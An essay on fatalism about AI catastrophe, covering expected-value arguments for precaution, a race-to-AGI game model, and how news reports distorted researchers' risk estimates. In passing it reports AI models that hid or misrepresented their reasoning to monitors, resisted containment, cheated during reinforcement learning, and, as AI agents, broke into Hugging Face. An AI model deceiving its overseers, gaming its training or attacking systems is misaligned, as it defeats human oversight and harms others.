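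Cicero argues in *On Fate* that people who say a true statement about the future cannot become false are only explaining what the words mean, and have not shown that fate compels anything. Even if something will happen, it doesn't follow that it would have happened whatever people did.

The philosopher Michael Dummett moved the argument to wartime London in "Bringing About the Past" (1964). When the sirens sound, a fatalist refuses to take shelter. He reasons that either a bomb will kill him or it won't. If it will, precautions won't work, and if it won't, he doesn't need them.

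Dummett replies that the argument confuses two senses of "if". Suppose the man will in fact survive. Then it is true in a weak sense that if he takes no precautions he will survive, simply because he will survive. But to show that precautions are unnecessary, he needs the stronger claim that he would survive even without them. His survival may depend on his running to the shelter. The argument seems to work because he proves the weak claim and then uses the strong one.

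Precaution can be worthwhile even when disaster is likely. Suppose that in a very heavy air raid, 90 of every 100 people in the street die and 80 of every 100 in the shelter. Most people who run to the shelter will die, but running there is still right. Now suppose a treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 90% to 80%. The treaty would save 800 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation, even though the catastrophe would probably still happen. If it did, a fatalist might wrongly take that as proof that the treaty had been useless.

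However, Chrysippus and Dummett do not show that any particular precaution works. Calling a doctor does not cure every disease. A fatalist about AI could argue that no method of controlling it will be ready in time and that nobody can stop companies from building it. These claims about remedies need their own evidence, because even strong evidence that AI is dangerous does not establish either of them.

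### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky came close to fatalism in a post known as "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that if the most careful companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with more dignity. Readers could take the post as an April Fools' joke, but Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recalls hearing Yudkowsky say much the same on other days.

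The title sounds like advice to give up, but the post recommends continuing to work. Yudkowsky defines dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If the chance of survival is s, the odds are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Here are two improvements of one percentage point each, using natural logarithms:

From 1% to 2%: ln(2/98) − ln(1/99) ≈ 0.70

From 50% to 51%: ln(51/49) − ln(50/50) ≈ 0.04

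The first improvement earns nearly 18 times as much dignity as the second, although each saves 80 million lives in expectation, because the score measures progress on the problem rather than lives saved. On the logistic curve in the previous section, the work that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. People who think the chance is tiny can therefore do excellent work and see it barely change. Measuring their progress in log-odds lets them tell good work from bad and gives them a reason to carry on.

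Yudkowsky's post uses the language of fatalism, but its advice to raise the log-odds of survival assumes that actions make a difference. He writes of doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%", but he must mean a small number that rounds to zero, because doubling a chance of exactly zero would achieve nothing. He also imagines a reader asking whether dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting, and he calls the idea ridiculous.

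Yudkowsky admits to working less hard than he did when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%. That is consistent with the logistic curve, since the same effort would have raised the chance by far more then.

Averaging the log-odds score over possible results can be misleading. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project would certainly raise it to 2%, while another has a 1 in 20 chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise does nothing. The second project is better because it gives an overall chance of 3.45%, but its average gain in log-odds is only 0.23, compared with 0.70 for the first. Calculating the overall chance first and then taking its log-odds avoids this error.

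Another reason Yudkowsky distrusted long shots was that he had watched people adopt a hopeful assumption because they thought everyone was doomed without it, then do the same at the next obstacle. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of existing. He also thought desperate schemes usually do harm, and ruled out lying or abandoning ordinary ethics to save the world.

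### Replies to Yudkowsky

Ladish accepts the strategy but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing, because people normally use it about terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game and prepares to use them, knowing they probably won't come.

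Several commenters thought this expression was itself dangerous because people don't know all the ways humanity might survive AI, whereas card players know what is in their deck. Someone who thinks they have found the only way may take terrible risks for it and ruin others they never noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to devise a very damaging plan than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could do more harm than many sensible ones do good. Ladish answered that violent or crazy plans are mostly bad plans, and that too few people were trying to come up with good ones.

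Which phrase is better depends on how readers respond, and the evidence is anecdotal. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. But one reader of Yudkowsky's post said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

Holden Karnofsky disagreed about the odds. In "Success without Dignity" (2023), he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and people could then use them to study and restrain more dangerous ones. Karnofsky observed that most successful human projects look messy up close; a bed net with holes, for example, can still prevent malaria.

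How hopeless the situation is affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks only a miracle can save humanity will want to buy time and look for geniuses. Karnofsky thought the outcome was still open enough for ordinary work on security, safety standards and public communication to improve the odds. He suspected that some people found the more hopeless view attractive because it excused them from this duller work.

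One of his reasons for hope has weakened since then. He was encouraged that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, although he guessed this would change. Reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways companies improve their models, and OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating during this kind of training. His broader point does not depend on how models learn, because an imperfect safeguard can still lower the risk.

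Defenders of the default claim also answer the charge of fatalism by pointing out that the claim is a reason to halt development. Suppose the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 70%, and a treaty would cut it to 60%. If superintelligence had a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe, the treaty would reduce the overall risk by 9.5 percentage points. If that chance were 10%, the treaty would reduce the overall risk by only one point. The more likely someone thinks superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, the more they should value preventing it, provided they think prevention is possible.

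Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has acted on this reasoning. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained that it had chosen its blunt message because that message "has the best chance of real success", and described its communications work as a means to its policy goals. Yudkowsky had by then called for an international ban that governments would back with force if necessary.

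### The belief that somebody will build it anyway

Another kind of fatalism is the belief that competition will make companies and governments race ahead whatever anyone does, even if safe AI is possible and a halt would be wise.

There is good evidence that AI companies face pressure to keep building. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

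The economist David Tan models this pressure mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). In his model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

Suppose two countries are competing for a prize of $100 trillion. Deploying the system costs $10 trillion, and there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe costing each country $1,000 trillion. The expected results, in trillions of dollars, are:

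Going first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

Coming second: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Going first is a terrible gamble, but it is still $70 trillion better than coming second. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, both results would be $200 trillion worse and the difference would still be $70 trillion. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, so it does not deter either country. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations where rivals rationally deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

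A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the risk from its own system at 20% and the risk from its rival's at 30%, coming second costs it $300 trillion, and the advantage of going first rises to $170 trillion. The countries that most fear a catastrophe may therefore race hardest. Both countries could believe they are the more careful, but they cannot both be right.

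But the model takes it for granted that the rival is racing. If both countries hold back, neither gains or loses anything. Assuming that each has an even chance of being first when both race, the expected results for one country are:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country races | −165 | −130 |
| This country holds back | −200 | 0 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, so mutual racing and mutual restraint can both sustain themselves. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than about 21%. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, a chance of about 10% would be enough. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier when the rival could choose either way, which is almost the reverse of Tan's result. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in an earlier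 model when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first, but argues that their model describes rivals who have not started racing yet.

For the risk to cancel out, it must also be the same whoever deploys. Holding back would be the better choice, even against a rival certain to race, if it delayed the first deployment and gave researchers time to cut the risk from 20% to below 13%.

Leaders may not see the situation this way. A government that puts the risk at 1% expects to gain from deploying first, so it will race even if its rival holds back. Persuading leaders that the danger is real can therefore matter a great deal.

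Tan proposes three changes that would weaken the race:

- **Liability.** A developer would deposit money in advance and lose it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. To match society's interest fully, Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost one player, which nobody could pay. But in the example, a certain loss of just over $70 trillion would remove the advantage of going first. Even that is far beyond any company, though a smaller prize would need a smaller deposit.
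- **Sharing the prize.** If the country that came second were guaranteed about 44% of the prize, neither would gain by going first.
- **Verification.** Inspectors could reassure each side that the other was years from deploying. Close to the finish, however, the same information might set off a sprint, so Tan would combine inspections with a shared prize.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The early evidence is mixed. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about developing more powerful systems safely. OpenAI then slowed the release of Astra because of its hacking ability. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed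 the safeguards it had set out. One company therefore slowed down without waiting for its rival, which someone who believes the race is unstoppable would not expect, although delaying a product is much easier to accept than giving up a decisive advantage.

Countries have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it is wrong to say that rivals never restrain themselves. Such agreements can still fail, as when the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty for years.

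### Similar fears, different conclusions

People who know the most about a danger can share a fear and still disagree about what to do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

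Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another debate is whether companies should keep their most advanced models internal and release only products built with them.

None of these positions is fatalist. Someone who wants to stop training believes that stopping would help, and someone who wants to keep a model internal believes that its release is the main danger. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the second view, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack supports the spokesperson's point, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. These people disagree mainly about which remedy works, and they cannot settle that by appealing to the fear they share.

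The sources were anonymous, and the article does not show how many employees hold each view. Some told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. An employee who expects executives to ignore every warning may be close to fatalism, but one who takes a warning to a reporter presumably hopes it will change something.

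### How belief in doom might fulfil itself

Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. These are separate claims, because a belief's harmful effects are not evidence that it is false. He does not explain how the belief would fulfil itself, but it could do so in several ways.

The simplest is that people give up, which doubled the overall risk in the worked example at the start. A discouraged head of safety at a leading company might lower the chance of adequate safety effort, though one discouraged reader hardly would. Belief in doom could also make somebody work harder, as it apparently did for the reader who took up alignment research. The effect depends on whether people think their work can help, so a high P(doom) does less damage than fatalism.

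Fatalism can fulfil itself more directly through what rivals expect of each other. In the racing example, if two governments each think there is less than a 21% chance that the other will hold back, both will race and confirm each other's suspicions. If both had been more trusting, both would have held back, and their trust would have proved correct. A commentator who tells each government that the other will never stop helps make that true, even if the commentator opposes the race.

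Amodei describes a political backlash. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. The issue became polarised, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks. He may be right about what caused the backlash, but money and international rivalry could have produced the same change. The people he describes were also demanding action, so his account is more an argument against exaggeration than against fatalism.

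AI models might also learn the belief that catastrophe is the default outcome. If a model can pick up rebellious behaviour from science fiction, as Amodei fears, confident predictions of doom might have a similar effect. But a novel or an honest warning could do this as easily as a fatalist's essay. Developers could address this by changing the training data, without anyone having to change their mind about the risk of catastrophe.

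### Questions that reveal the slide

A few questions can help a reader find where an argument has gone from precaution to fatalism:

- **"Will happen" if people do what?** A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes cannot show that intervention is useless.
- **Did the number begin as a forecast or as a planning assumption?** If somebody chose it to test a safeguard, it is not evidence of what will happen.
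- **How much would the best available precaution lower the risk?** A writer who has discussed only the size of the danger has not answered this.
- **Does "nobody can" mean "nobody will"?** The first is a claim about what is possible, and the second is a prediction about people, who sometimes change their minds.
- **Would the same argument tell someone to stay in the street during an air raid?** If it would, the argument is faulty whatever the risk from AI.

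Axios ran Mills's article under a headline that called the models "too powerful to ever release". The article itself says that many employees do not believe the companies can release them safely, and that researchers have not found a way to control the most advanced ones, though some insiders think they will find one. The word "ever" presents an unsolved problem as permanent. A reader would notice the difference by asking what would have to change before a release became safe.

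It is harder to notice a shift from precaution to fatalism in oneself than in others. It helps to write down an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, with the date and the reasons for it. If the estimate rises from 20% to 60% over a year, the new reasons should include something learned about AI or about people's efforts to control it. A bad month, or a year spent reading the same few pessimists, doesn't justify the increase.

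Fatalism can also be an excuse, because someone who decides that nothing can help no longer has to choose between imperfect policies, argue with colleagues or give up a well-paid job. Hope can be an excuse too, if a person believes in a plan only because the alternative is unbearable. In either case, they can ask whether they would still hold the belief if it required them to do something difficult tomorrow.

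## Stating a risk so that listeners hear the right claim

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that can improve itself. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Arise News' *‘AI Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade’* reproduces most of his posts, including one in which he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

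Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. In a further post, which the radio station Gaydio reported, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself. Samuel Marks, then another research lead at Anthropic, also joined the discussion.

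| | Event | By when | Probability | Proposed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone, as AI developers believe | End of the decade | None given | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% | None |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad could happen | The next few years | None given | None |

None of these posts claims that catastrophe is the default outcome. "More than 10%" could mean 60%, but someone who meant 60% is unlikely to put it that way. Hubinger may still think that catastrophe is likely if nobody makes a special effort, since the overall risk can be low even when that conditional risk is high, but he did not say so. None of the three said that nothing could be done.

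### What changed in the news reports

The Irish Times changed both the speaker and the date of the forecast. A humorous column asked why anyone should pay into a pension with a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup, in 2030, and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The number came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and was talking about the period up to 2036. Coxon, who had resigned in protest, gave no number.

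If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the 2030 World Cup. Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet, so his figure for 2030 may be even lower.

The opening of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made a similar mistake by saying that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade". But Axios then quoted each of them at length, so an attentive reader could notice the difference between the end of this decade and ten years from now.

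A report can also change the conditions attached to an estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounded Hubinger's "more than 10%" down to 10% and added that this was the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. A reader might believe Maxwell's version, think there is an even chance that companies will adopt proper safeguards, and expect these to cut the risk to 1%. That reader would put the overall risk at 5.5%, about half of what Hubinger probably meant.

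Other changes made the statements sound more certain. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Hubinger warns that "there is" a greater than 10% chance of extinction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) says he "believes there is", which shows that the figure is an opinion. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful still, and explained that Anthropic had not officially adopted the figure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted Hubinger correctly but then reported that Anthropic was "not on a path" to finding a plan. That is a stronger claim than saying Anthropic is not clearly on track, because a company that is not clearly on track may still find a plan.

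A headline can turn a warning into fatalism. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* implies that companies can do nothing, even though they supposedly know AI could kill everyone. The article itself describes substantial work by Anthropic, including automated audits and safety tests, and questions whether it will be enough.

The computer scientist Cal Newport heard Hubinger's estimate as a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused the company of building what it believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and having no interest in stopping. An estimate that a product might kill people is not a threat to kill them. But Newport's anger is easy to understand, because Hubinger didn't explain in his post why a company should keep building something that one of its own safety researchers thinks might kill everyone.

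Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that researchers and the public hear estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differently. Inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's reaction seems more natural, and researchers who mean only that they are very unsure should say so instead.

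Some listeners suspected a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes a financial motive less likely, but it does not make the forecast more accurate.

The size of the audience is not evidence for the forecast either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, while a very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's post. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true.

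### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

Later that month, the warnings led to a public quarrel between two writers who agree on much else. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was tired of hearing the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker call such fears paranoid and preposterous, so he challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, but set out his objections. Alexander replied, and Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November.

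Alexander and Pinker clearly disagree about likelihood. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in five and, in another post, at one in three. Pinker gives no figure but calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". That is a fair complaint about how unreliable such estimates are, but it applies equally to very low ones.

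Pinker and Alexander disagree partly about how a catastrophe could happen. Pinker thinks the scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He is also reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply.

They are closer on precautions. A Chinese summary of Pinker's letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability for harm and human control. Alexander wants better safety research too, but he would also slow AI down by international agreement. Robbins, whose verdict is a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that both men want regulation and neither wants to ban AI. (Robbins also says, however, that Alexander sees a permanent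 ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails.)

Pinker's safeguards are worth having even if the risk of extinction is negligible, because they would also prevent smaller disasters. He can therefore support them without making the precaution claim, which is about catastrophe. The case for a slowdown depends much more on the size of the risk, so his disagreement with Alexander about likelihood has its greatest practical effect there. On the assumptions used earlier for a one-year worldwide pause, Alexander's estimate of 20% would justify the pause, but a fraction of 1% would not.

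At other points each man answers something the other did not say. Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an AI with "perfect omniscience". Alexander replies that he need only claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI cannot surpass people, but it does not show that such an AI would want to get rid of them.

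Alexander also overstates Pinker's position. He writes that Pinker seems to have thought further progress implausible at every stage, and quotes Pinker's doubt in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially". A person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect AI to improve. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, so Alexander didn't need the stronger accusation.

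Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), has the same kind of problem with dates. It opens with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker says that Alexander has given no dates for extinction but that 2027 was the authors' most likely year, while acknowledging that their median dates were later.

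Alexander has since dated some of the earlier steps in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He thinks it is as likely as not that at least ten more years will then pass before people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He also says he no longer relies on the shorter timelines in *AI 2027*. Readers who remember only Pinker's opening will think Alexander expects the world to end within four years. Even a thorough refutation of that one story would leave most of his 20% unaffected.

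Neither man forecasts catastrophe as the default outcome overall, since even one in three is well below one half. Alexander might accept that it is the default if nobody slows AI down, and the argument would be easier to follow if he gave a separate figure for that case.

### What frightening messages do

Pinker also argues that dramatising doom does nothing to deal with the real dangers. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further and told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts increases the risk. She says frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to undeserving people who promise them safety. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument, though mostly on other topics.

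The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), combined results from 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. The studies, many of them about health, compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size of effect, the average person who received a frightening message was further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

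Messages that told people what they could do had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, about twice the 0.21 for messages that did not, but the two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired, which counts against the idea that fear usually paralyses people.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) covers only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it. It reports that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. There were few such experiments, so how fear affects people who feel helpless is still an open question.

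That question is crucial for AI because a person frightened of superintelligence can't stop it alone, whereas a smoker frightened of cancer can stop smoking. The September warnings also gave the public little to do. A Fortune (2026) reporter writes that a friend, an arts journalist, asked for her thoughts on the coming AI apocalypse "and what to do about it". In his posts, Coxon mostly asked AI researchers to reconsider their work. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that he later admitted he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity.

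Climate change is a closer comparison, because it also depends mainly on governments and companies. Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students a news article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they report that the disastrous ending made students who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical about global warming. A second experiment, with 45 people, had a similar result. Both samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

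*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased sharing of climate change information the most, by 12.1%. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. Someone who judges a warning by how widely it spreads could therefore badly overestimate what it achieves.

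The messages in these experiments were gloomy, but they did not tell people that nothing would help. The nearest evidence on fatalism comes from surveys. Marlon and colleagues' *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019) found that Americans who thought people could not affect the climate, because it was in the hands of God or nature, were less likely to support climate policies, while those who doubted that enough other people cared were more likely to support them. However, people who already oppose a policy may adopt fatalism as an excuse, so the survey does not show whether the fatalism or the opposition came first.

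For AI itself, the best evidence comes from three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), with 10,800 participants in total. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They showed participants headlines about catastrophe, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against one common objection to extinction warnings, but it provides little evidence about whether such warnings make people act or despair.

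Opinion polls cannot fill this gap. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes a 9 September survey of about 2,300 people, in which 64% thought advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. One commentator thought attitudes had changed as much in one week as they normally would in a year. But the poll had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, and critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI.

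Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether adding a proposed action to an extinction warning makes people more willing to act, or less fatalistic. It is also unclear how long any such effect would last, whether listeners remember the date and conditions of a forecast, and whether they take "default" to mean "most likely".

Researchers could study these questions cheaply by giving people the same estimate with or without its conditions, and with or without a proposed step. A week later, they could ask what the speaker had predicted, by when, and whether anyone could prevent it. With about 325 people hearing each of two versions, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 0.43 and 0.21.

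### How to state a risk

Even careful writers can drop a condition when they summarize a claim. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, states the default claim properly when it says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert this. But it then sums up the claim by saying that research labs are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction", which leaves out the chance that the labs fail or governments stop them.

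The event being estimated can also change when people collect estimates from different speakers. In its article on the extinction debate, Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include much milder outcomes. Hinton's own figures vary too. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting 10% within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion putting the existential threat above 50%.

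A speaker can avoid most of these problems by covering six points. Hubinger's posts covered three of them:

| Point | What to say | What Hubinger said |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Whether it is extinction, loss of control or a smaller disaster | AI kills all humans |
| Date | A calendar year, if possible | "Within the next decade" |
| Conditions | What the speaker assumes people will do about the danger | Nothing |
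| Probability | A number and whose it is, or a plain statement that there is none | More than 10%, his personal view |
| Proposed step | What should happen, and who should do it | Nothing |
| Expected effect | How much the step would lower the risk | Nothing |

A speaker with no trustworthy number should say so instead of guessing. "I can't put a probability on this, but I think it is serious enough to justify outside testing" is a good precautionary claim. Naming a year is also better than saying "this decade", which journalists confused with "the next decade" within a day.

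Following these points, Hubinger might have written:

> I personally think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. This overall estimate already allows for the safety work and regulation I expect. Today's models pose little risk. I am worried about future AI that builds smarter versions of itself, because Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. I am not proposing a particular step, and I don't know how much any one step would help.

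The second sentence and the last are guesses about what he meant, and only he could correct them. If the 10% was his estimate for a world without further safety work, the second sentence should say that instead. The last sentence may sound weak, but listeners who hear that the question of what would help is still open are less likely to assume that nothing would.

The statement would be much more useful if it included a proposed step to reduce the risk. Suppose Hubinger supported a two-year international ban on improving models and thought it would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. Those numbers are invented, but anyone who heard them could work out that the ban would save 240 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation, and weigh that against the ban's downsides. They could also dispute the 7% without disputing the 10%.

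Few people will read the whole statement, so the most important parts have to fit into a headline. "Anthropic safety lead puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%" gives the speaker, event, date and probability, and is one word shorter than the headline on Maxwell's article.
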